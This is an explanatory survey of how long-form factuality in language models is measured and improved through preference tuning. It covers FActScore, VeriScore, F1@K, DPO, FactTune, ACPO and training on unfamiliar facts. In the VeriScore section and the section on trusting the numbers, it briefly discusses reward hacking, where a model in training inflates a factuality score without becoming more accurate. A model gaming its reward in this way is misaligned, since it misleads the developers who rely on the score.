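# Preference tuning for factual long answers, and whether its gains add to those of inference-time methods

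## What counts as an unsupported claim in a long answer, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Researchers call the false parts hallucinations. In a short answer, a reader can often check the one fact that matters. A long answer, such as a biography or an explanation of an illness, may contain forty separate statements, and a false one reads just like a true one.

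Developers can reduce unsupported claims by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Factuality tuning does this by training the model on pairs of its own answers to prefer the more accurate one, often with a loss called direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers can instead leave the weights alone and change how they run the model, for instance how it picks each next token or which of several drafts it returns. Whether the gains from one approach add to those from the other depends a good deal on how one counts errors.

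### Factual errors and unfaithful answers

A factual error is a false statement. An unfaithful statement departs from a document that the user supplied, even if the statement is true. For example, if a newspaper article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the year makes a factual error but is faithful to the article. Correcting the year without saying so would make the summary unfaithful. Tests of long answers mostly concern factual errors, because the model gets a question without a document and has to answer from what it learned in training.

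An unsupported claim is a statement in an answer that a chosen knowledge source does not support. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) judges claims against a chosen source because nobody can, in practice, check them against the world directly, and sources sometimes conflict. The right source is whichever one the reader has reason to trust.

"Unsupported" is a broader category than "false" because it includes claims that a source neither confirms nor contradicts. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Song and colleagues combined the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one unsupported category of 144 claims, though the evidence refuted only nine of them.

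### Why one verdict per answer fails

Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers to check biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine to a language model). Each system's biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words and between 26 and 41 separate facts. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. A single true/false label for each biography would be "false" in nearly every case, and would not distinguish one wrong date from an invented career.

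ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems did worse in the later part of a biography than in the earlier part. Min and colleagues suggest that models start with facts that are common in their training text, such as nationality and profession, and that an early mistake leads to more. Whatever the cause, a model that stops sooner will tend to look more accurate.

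### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The standard method is to score each claim in the answer separately. A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable fact. A search step then retrieves passages relevant to each claim from the reference source. A second model call compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims labeled supported.

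In one example from the FActScore data, a model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television shows. The sentence was split into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in one of the shows and the meaning of that show's initials. It did not support the two claims that she appeared in the other shows. The fact-checkers marked the last two claims, that those other programs are TV shows, as irrelevant because Wikipedia does not confirm that she appeared in them.

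FActScore usually tests models on biographies and checks their claims against Wikipedia. A model's score is its average precision over the prompts it answered. Based on the fact-checkers' labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. PerplexityAI's score is lower than one might expect, because it could have copied the right Wikipedia page. Its citations were also little help in spotting errors, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

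The score excludes refusals, which made up 14% of ChatGPT's responses, and doesn't measure how many facts an answer contains. Min and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

### Precision, detail and length

If an answer about a person contains 30 supported and 20 unsupported claims, its precision is 30/50, or 0.60. If an editor deletes ten unsupported claims that are false, precision rises to 30/40, or 0.75, and the reader loses nothing of value. If the editor instead keeps only five safe facts, such as the person's name, nationality and job, precision reaches 1.00, but the answer tells the reader very little.

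Two other quantities show the difference. Length is the number of words or tokens in the answer. Detail is the number of supported claims, which stays at 30 after the first edit and drops to five after the second. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because a model can make an answer longer by adding false claims, which adds no detail.

What one would really like to know is recall, the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that the answer actually gives. For an open question nobody has the full list of such facts. Wei and colleagues proposed a workaround in 2024, along with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Their workaround fixes a number K of supported claims at which an answer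 counts as complete. With S supported claims out of T in total:

precision P = S / T

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low. Applied to the example, it gives:

| Answer | Claims | Detail | Precision | F1@K, K = 30 | F1@K, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
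| Ten false claims removed | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Five safe facts kept | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The ranking looks sensible with K at 30, but the stub wins with K at 5, so the choice of K matters. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the compared models produced in each domain, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday ChatGPT prompts. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison.

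Setting K from the pool of models being compared has caused problems in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared several factuality-tuned models with the original model they were tuned from. For biographies, K, the median number of claims, was 5 when the pool included five variants of a model that answers in one sentence, and 29 in a different pool. The original model's score on identical answers was 0.442 with the lower K and 0.331 with the higher one. Papers also differ in which claims they count. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower K than counting all claims.

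F1@K also favors long answers. Song and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-3.5. One wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0, while the other wrote fewer than nine and averaged 43.5. They attributed the gap to recall. It is hard to justify penalizing the shorter answers when a question needs only a few sentences.

A more direct approach is to build the missing list of facts. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve documents on the question, extract facts from them, merge the duplicates and use a judge model to check which of those facts the answer covers. They can also weight each fact by its importance. Across six models, coverage of the reference facts never exceeded 11% for biographies and ranged from 30% to 44% on LongFact. They conclude that models are better at precision than at recall, although on LongFact three of the six scored higher on recall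 than on precision. The approach doesn't depend on rival models, but it does depend on what the search returns. Most experiments on factuality tuning still report precision alone, or precision with F1@K.

### Claims worth checking

FActScore and SAFE are both meant to turn the whole text into claims, but much ordinary writing doesn't convert well. Song and colleagues found that the claims produced by SAFE's extraction steps included "3.2 is a number" and a remark about somebody's grandfather assembling a television. The model gains a point for the first, though it is trivial, and loses points for the second because a search engine cannot confirm it.

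VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. It reads each sentence together with its neighbors so that it can replace pronouns such as "he" with names before searching. It then uses each claim as a Google Search query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results.

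Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments, but the setup favored VeriScore. The annotators were told to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to leave out. To save money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its final relevance check, which discards claims not worth checking. They had found that this check discards verifiable claims too.

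VeriScore does not check relevance, so it credits any supported claim, even if it is off topic or nearly duplicates another. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, it twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell for every model that answered at length, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking questions. Those drops are upper limits, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals. Still, a metric that rewards off-topic claims is open to reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to raise its score without improving its answers.

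Complicated claims are also hard to check with VeriScore. It judges claims against search snippets, and no snippet is likely to settle whether Germany is keeping its competitive edge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that for such claims it is hard to tell a hallucination from a true statement that is difficult to look up.

### How reliable the automatic scores are

Human checking is slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite the FActScore team's experience that a professional took about nine minutes to check one biography and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Factuality tuning needs scores for thousands of answers, so almost every experiment relies on automatic checkers.

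Automatic checks can also be expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 running VeriScore on 400 answers with commercial models, or roughly $2.60 per answer, compared with about $4 for a human. They then trained free open-weight models to do the same work. Chen and colleagues later cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

Disagreement among human annotators limits how accurately unsupported claims can be measured. In the FActScore study, pairs of fact-checkers gave the same label to 96% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in PerplexityAI's. In the VeriScore study, all three annotators agreed on 82% of 50 shared claims.

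Min and colleagues report that their automatic version of FActScore comes within two points of the human score. At least one variant came that close for each of the three systems, but no single variant did so for all three. One variant, which combines retrieval, a small Llama model and a second statistical check, missed the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Without the second check, the error fell to 0.1 for PerplexityAI but rose to 14.1 for InstructGPT and 17.1 for ChatGPT.

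Verdicts on single claims are less reliable than totals. The combined variant's F1 score for identifying unsupported claims, out of 100, was 83.2 on InstructGPT's biographies, 70.5 on ChatGPT's and 53.3 on PerplexityAI's. An average over many biographies can still be accurate because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. This cancelling probably helps factuality tuning less, because tuning depends on judging which of two individual answers is more accurate, and each may contain only a few dozen claims.

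The most recent audit, by Amatya and colleagues, tested VeriScore. Two of the researchers labeled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their labels on 84% of the claims they agreed on. The two annotators matched each other on 78% of all 300, which is a harder test because it includes the claims they disagreed about. Most of VeriScore's errors were supported claims that it rejected. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision figures are more likely to be too low than too high. The audit is small, and the annotators worked on the study themselves.

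Splitting the text into claims seems to be the safer step, at least in that the claims match what the answer said. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors reviewed 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense out of context. But when Amatya and colleagues ran their extractor twice on the same answers, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the score changes if two extractors split the same text into different numbers of claims.

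The choice of evidence source matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked their biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two of the five tuned models scored below the untrained model when checked against web search but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

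Scores from separate studies can therefore hardly be compared. For biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia. Jafari and colleagues measured 8.0% with Wikipedia, and Chen and colleagues reported 25.9% using VeriScore. The prompts and settings also differed, so the evidence source does not explain the whole spread. A five-point gain is meaningful only if the same checker scored both models, using the same evidence source and the same K.

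## How does preference training teach a model to make fewer false claims?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and this training only partly rewards accuracy. Tian and colleagues give the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is very high whenever the text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, has a lower loss. When that model writes by sampling from those probabilities, it sometimes names a wrong city.

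Developers could instead train the model to imitate accurate answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But such answers contain facts the model never learned, so SFT may teach it to make claims that go beyond what it has learned. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) credit this explanation to John Schulman and use it to account for SFT's weak results in their tests. Training LLaMA-7B on biographies written by GPT-4 raised its factual precision only from 30.7% to 32.2%.

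If a model writes ten biographies of the same person, some will contain fewer errors than others. Preference training on these biographies can make the model write more like its more accurate answers. Tian and colleagues based a method called FactTune on this idea and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two open-weight models from Meta.

### From prompts to preference pairs

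The method starts with prompts and no human labels. For biographies, the model writes ten short paragraphs about each of 288 well-known people. It samples at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the ten answers differ. A scoring procedure then gives each answer a truthfulness score, averaged over its claims. The procedure pairs up all answers to the same prompt, marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and drops ties.

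Ten answers per prompt make 45 pairs, so 288 prompts yield up to 12,960 pairs. The second task asks six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, such as what the common symptoms of a stroke are. Each of those 900 prompts has six answers, which make 15 pairs, so the task yields up to 13,500 pairs. These numbers come from the version of the study presented at ICLR 2024. The November 2023 preprint by Tian and colleagues used the same number of medical prompts but 296 people for the biographies, which gave up to 13,320 biography pairs.

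Each of the ten biographies is paired with each of the other nine. Without ties, the best wins all nine of its pairs, the worst loses all nine, and the rest win some and lose some. Each pair records only which biography is better, so a pair with 81% and 80% true claims is recorded the same way as a pair with 95% and 40%.

Before preference training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all the sampled answers, good and bad, adapts the model to the task. The resulting model is both the starting point for preference training and the baseline for measuring its gains.

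### The objective and the DPO loss

The goal is a model that earns a high reward without moving far from where it started. Written out, training should

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer sampled from the model being trained. π(y|x) is the probability that this model assigns to y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy, the reference model, assigns to the same answer. The reference model is usually the model produced by SFT. The reward r(x, y) scores the answer's quality, and β (beta) sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference. Averaged over the model's answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward answers that score well because of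 quirks in the reward function.

Developers usually pursue this objective by training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning, which needs fresh answers throughout. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They began by solving the objective exactly. The best possible model is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

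where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward answers with higher rewards. If the reward were factual precision and β were 0.1, an answer ten percentage points more precise than its rival would gain on it by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

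Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every answer the model could write. Rearranging the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a preferred answer y_w beats a rejected answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in training in place of the best model then gives the DPO loss:

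L = −average of log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The average is over all pairs in the dataset. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L and needs only this fixed set of pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to produce the preferred answer, and about one twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, so the model's implied probability for the labeled preference is σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69. As the probability rises, the pair has less influence on the weights, which keeps easy pairs from dominating training.

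The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the preferred answer would be less likely than it was before training.

DPO also treats each answer as a whole. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and the label doesn't indicate which claims were false. If a biography with 14 true and 3 false claims beats one with 12 true and 6 false, training favors everything in the winner, including its 3 false claims. The method relies on false claims appearing more often in the losing answers across thousands of pairs.

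### Checking claims against Wikipedia

The training depends on truthfulness scores, and the most direct way to get them is to check each claim against a reference. Tian and colleagues do this in their FactTune-FS variant with FActScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a fine-tuned Llama-1 model to check them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia is needed only during training, and the trained model answers without looking anything up.

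This approach needs a good reference article for every training topic, so Tian and colleagues chose people and illnesses with Wikipedia pages. It also needs an accurate checker, but automatic verdicts on single claims are often wrong. Random mistakes probably do limited harm, since they mostly reverse the ranking of two answers that were close in accuracy. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the checker tends to reject some type of true claim, the training will teach the model to leave out claims of that type.

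### Using the model's confidence

The second variant, FactTune-MC (for "maximum confidence"), doesn't use a reference. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims as before and turns each one into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question has to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also get the answer "basketball", and the mix of answers would understate the model's confidence in the original claim. Llama-1 then answers each question 20 times. The procedure groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

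Suppose the model gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 in 70% of its attempts and as 1953 in the other 30%. The claim's score is then 0.7. A variant, FactTune-EC (for "expected confidence"), sums the squared shares instead, giving 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, this is the probability that an answer picked at random from its attempts is correct.

Neither score depends on what the biography said. A biography with the wrong year, 1953, gets the same 0.7 as one with the right year. FactTune-MC therefore rewards the choice of topic, and an answer scores well if it sticks to questions on which the model has a settled answer. Tian and colleagues describe this as their aim, and it may explain why biographies written by models tuned this way contain fewer correct claims than before tuning.

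The scoring method affects the result. Extracting full claims worked better than a cheaper method that resamples only names and other entities (81.9% against 74.2% precision on Llama-1 biographies). In their preprint, Tian and colleagues also found that grouping answers by a crude comparison of their words produced better biographies than asking GPT-3.5 whether two answers meant the same (84.0% against 79.4%). They suspect that the word comparison always errs in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both and so adds noise to the ranking. Because DPO uses only the ranking, a score with a consistent bias can be more useful than a noisy one.

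Confidence scoring takes a lot of computation. There are 2,880 training biographies with about 20 claims each, so making 20 attempts per claim means generating more than a million short answers, in addition to the calls to GPT-3.5.

### Counting agreement across answers

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACPO, a method that looks at where a model's answers to the same question agree. The model writes 30 answers to each question. ACPO splits them into sentences and treats each sentence as one claim. It then groups sentences with similar meanings using a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers.

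A sentence adds 1 to its answer's score if its group has at least two members, and subtracts 1 if it stands alone. An answer with two shared sentences and one lone sentence therefore scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The highest-scoring of the 30 answers becomes the preferred one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and DPO does the rest with β at 0.1. (The paper prints the DPO loss with a misplaced bracket, which puts the two answers in separate σ terms. The version in Tian and colleagues' paper is correct.)

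After tuning, biographies by Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had a precision of 51.8% with the subtraction and 46.9% without it. The score is a sum, whereas FActScore is an average. An answer with ten shared sentences and two lone ones therefore scores 8, while an answer with five shared sentences and no lone ones scores 5. The shorter answer would rank higher if answers were ranked by their proportion of shared sentences.

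ACPO's main attraction is how quickly it builds preference data, at 3.3 seconds per question, not counting sampling. Having GPT-4 verify each sentence instead took 922 seconds per question, and having it both extract and verify the claims took 1,376. If the 2,097 training questions from LongFact run one after another, ACPO takes about two hours, while extracting and verifying claims with GPT-4 takes 33 days.

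ACPO's consistency check is crude, though. It counts a false sentence as consistent if just one of the other 29 answers contains a similar sentence. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, about nine of 30 biographies would give the wrong year, which is more than enough to earn the point. It is also doubtful that an embedding model reliably distinguishes two sentences that differ only in a year.

ACPO compares well with FactAlign, a method that trains on verdicts from an external fact-checker. Its precision was 1.95 points higher on average across two models and two test sets. Part of that lead arose because Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues had ACPO always pick the most likely next token, while the other models sampled at random. When all the models use the same setting, ACPO's lead averages 1.2 points, and FactAlign is ahead for Llama-3-8B on LongFact. Phi-3's answers also became shorter, which tends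 to raise precision.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

Zhang and colleagues take the simplest approach and ask the model itself whether each claim is true. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims and writes a question for each. The model then gets the question, with the claim as a proposed answer, and must choose "True" or "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the answer's score. In the birth-year example, a well-calibrated model would give 1953 a score of about 0.3, so this method, unlike FactTune-MC, can distinguish the wrong year from the right one.

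The models were overconfident in practice, so Zhang and colleagues added a stage that trains the model to judge its own answers. They took about 82,000 questions with known answers, had the model answer each one 30 times, and trained it to label the correct answers true and the incorrect ones false. The method is less self-sufficient than its name suggests, because it needs those known answers.

The extra stage accounted for most of the gain in precision. For Llama-2-7B, the precision of biographies was 40.5% before tuning, 42.7% after tuning on the plain true/false scores, and 46.5% after tuning on the scores from the practiced model. The number of false claims per biography rose from 12.7 to 14.4, but the number of correct ones rose faster, from 8.8 to 12.1. Zhang and colleagues also tried FactTune-MC and got 42.7%, but this was hardly a fair trial because they trained on only 50 prompts,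 as they acknowledge in a footnote.

None of these studies compared all four kinds of score on equal terms. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues left out Zhang's method because the code was unavailable, and they left out FactTune because it would have needed two million GPT-3.5 calls on their data.

### Why a model's own answers can reveal its errors

A model can become more accurate without any outside information because it often gets a fact wrong in one attempt and right in another. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model "knows" and what it "tells". The model's attempts will mostly agree if the training text stated a fact often and clearly, but they will vary if the fact was rare or absent, because the model has to guess. Agreement between attempts is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a claim is true.

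Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama-2-7B picked the right option 54.3% of the time when it answered directly. It scored 65.0% when it rated each option as true or false and the top-rated option counted as its answer. Rating didn't help on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where direct answers were right 30.7% of the time and true/false ratings 29.7%.

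FactTune-MC works poorly when the model makes the same error consistently. If a false year appears on many websites, or the model confuses two people with the same name, the model may give the same wrong answer 18 times out of 20. FactTune-MC would score that claim at 0.9, while a true but little-known fact might get 0.3. Training on such scores makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because they will contain the same error.

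Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model rated a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one; chance would give 50%. The rate was 79.8% on CommonsenseQA but only 52.8% on the medical exam and 51.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common human misconceptions. The practice stage raised the medical exam and TruthfulQA rates to about 60%, which is still a poor basis for choosing between answers.

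ACPO provides more direct evidence that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. When Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues ran a second round of training on Phi-3, the average agreement score of its biographies rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but their precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. The team attributes this to overfitting on the training questions.

All these experiments used models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues expect larger models to be better judges of their own answers but did not test any.

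### What the tuning achieved

The table shows Tian and colleagues' results from the conference version of their paper. Each cell gives the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with precision in parentheses. For medical answers, a claim also had to be relevant to the question to count as correct.

| Model and task | SFT only | FactTune-FS | FactTune-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.54 / 6.54 (69.6%) | 14.51 / 3.74 (81.2%) | 9.74 / 2.42 (81.9%) |
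| Llama-1, medical | 9.96 / 6.86 (60.0%) | 12.60 / 4.18 (74.6%) | 11.51 / 5.56 (66.8%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 13.47 / 6.49 (68.7%) | 19.32 / 2.76 (88.0%) | 11.74 / 3.51 (78.3%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 10.68 / 6.22 (62.7%) | 13.29 / 2.97 (80.9%) | 12.94 / 5.26 (70.6%) |

FactTune-FS cut the number of incorrect claims by 39% to 57% and raised the number of correct ones in all four cases. FactTune-MC also reduced errors in all four, but on biographies this was partly because the models made fewer claims overall. Llama-1's biographies lost more than a quarter of their correct claims after FactTune-MC.

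The test people and illnesses were not in the training set, so the model can't have learned the facts it needed from the preference pairs. Training must have changed how it uses what it had already learned. The rise from 13.47 to 19.32 correct claims in Llama-2's biographies suggests that the SFT version was leaving out many facts the model had already learned.

However, that SFT version may be a weak baseline. According to the dataset description, Llama-1 wrote the training answers, so Llama-2 apparently learned to imitate an older model's biographies, including their errors. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, is a stronger baseline. Its biographies contained 21.41 correct and 6.30 incorrect claims, a precision of 77.4%, compared with 88.0% for FactTune-FS. The abstract gives the reduction in error rate as 53%, but the precision figures imply 47%.

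Gains were also much smaller when Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-FS to Llama-2-Chat. Precision rose from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions, or about five points each, compared with 18 or 19 points over the SFT baseline. Training on one task and testing on the other raised precision by only about two points, so most of the gain was evidently specific to the training task.

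Individual answers still contain obvious mistakes. In one example, the SFT version of Llama-1 produced a biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig that included a Tony nomination for directing the film *Lady Bird*, though Tonys are theatre awards. The FactTune-FS biography dropped that claim and added her year of birth, but it included a Best Actress nomination for the same film, in which she did not act, and listed the same two films twice. When GPT-4 compared 100 answers for fluency, it chose FactTune-FS over the SFT model only 33% of the time, but chose FactTune-MC in 75% of its comparisons.

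### How far to trust the numbers

The preprint and the conference version agree on the main result. In the preprint, Llama-2 biographies averaged 12.19 correct and 5.19 incorrect claims before tuning, and 17.06 and 2.00 after it. But some other results changed a lot when Tian and colleagues increased the number of test biographies from 59 to 125. In the preprint, the SFT version of Llama-1 made 12.16 incorrect claims per biography, almost twice as many as in the conference version. Its precision was 56.8%, so FactTune-FS improved precision by 24 points, compared with 12 in the conference version. FactTune-MC's precision on Llama-2 biographies fell from 84.6% in the preprint to 78.3% in the conference version. The later figures are more reliable because they come from larger test sets.

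Reward hacking is a more basic concern, because Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs for FactTune-FS and to grade the results. To test for it, they hired people through Prolific to count the facts and errors in 25 answers per model, using the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Llama-1 answers | SFT only | FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human count | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
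| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical, human count | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

The human counts confirm the improvement. They match FActScore's gain on biographies, but on medical questions FActScore's gain was almost ten points too high. The human sample is small. Its figures are identical in both versions of the paper, so they probably describe the preprint's models. GPT-4's error counts also closely tracked FActScore's.

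The human checkers also used Wikipedia, so we can't tell from their counts whether the gain holds when claims are checked against other sources. Amatya and colleagues found reversals when they switched between Wikipedia and web search, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

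## Which training data and which loss reduce false claims best?

Tian and colleagues built their preference pairs from answers that a model had written from memory, so even the preferred answers contained errors. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead tuned a model on more accurate examples, which were biographies it had written with the relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt, but the tuned model made far more false claims than before.

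### The FLAME pilot study

Lin and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of Llama-2 7B. The model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with retrieval, where a search system added ten Wikipedia passages to the prompt. The team used these biographies for SFT and then for DPO, and tested the tuned models without retrieval on the 183 people from the FActScore study.

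| Llama-2 7B | Imitated or preferred answers | Rejected answers | Correct / incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, from memory | – | – | 14.4 / 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Untuned, with retrieval | – | – | 18.6 / 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT | From memory | – | 13.4 / 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT | With retrieval | – | 13.5 / 23.7 | 35.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | From memory, higher score | From memory, lower score | 15.4 / 20.7 | 41.6 |
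| SFT, then DPO | With retrieval | From memory | 12.7 / 34.9 | 23.5 |

The biographies written with retrieval were 16 points more accurate than those written from memory, but training a model to imitate them produced a slightly less accurate one. The difference was much larger with DPO. Training on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by FActScore, raised precision from 37.9 to 41.6. Training on pairs that preferred retrieval-assisted answers lowered precision from 35.7 to 23.5 and added 11 incorrect claims per biography.

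Besides the source of the preferred answer, the two DPO runs differ in their starting SFT models and in how the preferred answer was chosen. The first run used FActScore, while the second always preferred the retrieval-assisted answer, even if it was less accurate. However, mislabeled pairs are unlikely to explain a 12-point drop, since most of the labels were probably right.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect of SFT on the much larger Llama-2 70B. The model scored 44.7 on biographies after SFT on human-written answers and 48.5 after SFT on its own answers.

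### Does training on unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess?

Lin and colleagues offer the same explanation that Zhang and colleagues gave for the weak results of SFT: the retrieval-assisted biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. Suppose one of them gives the birth year of an obscure chemist, copied from Wikipedia. The model can't derive that year from what it has already learned, but it can learn that biographies of obscure people state a birth year, so it makes one up for the next obscure person.

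Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a testable hypothesis. They call a training example unfamiliar if the pre-trained model does badly on its question. The model can't easily learn the right answer to each such question, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer usually follows them. The best it can do without using the question is a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers P that minimizes

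sum of L(P, s_i) over all unfamiliar examples i

where s_i is the target answer (or the reward function, in reinforcement learning) and L is the training loss. If the hypothesis is right, changing only the unfamiliar training examples should change how the model answers unfamiliar test questions.

Kang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the options. In the second, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favored the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses spread over all four options, while the second's settled on B and C.

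The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions also did so for unfamiliar test questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random training questions instead, the model's refusals did not depend on familiarity.

The effect appears in reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. A model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average by answering. If abstaining also loses 3 points, answering is never worse on average. If abstaining scores zero, answering is better only when p is above 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when abstaining lost 3 points and abstained when it scored zero.

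Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied when the harm begins. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

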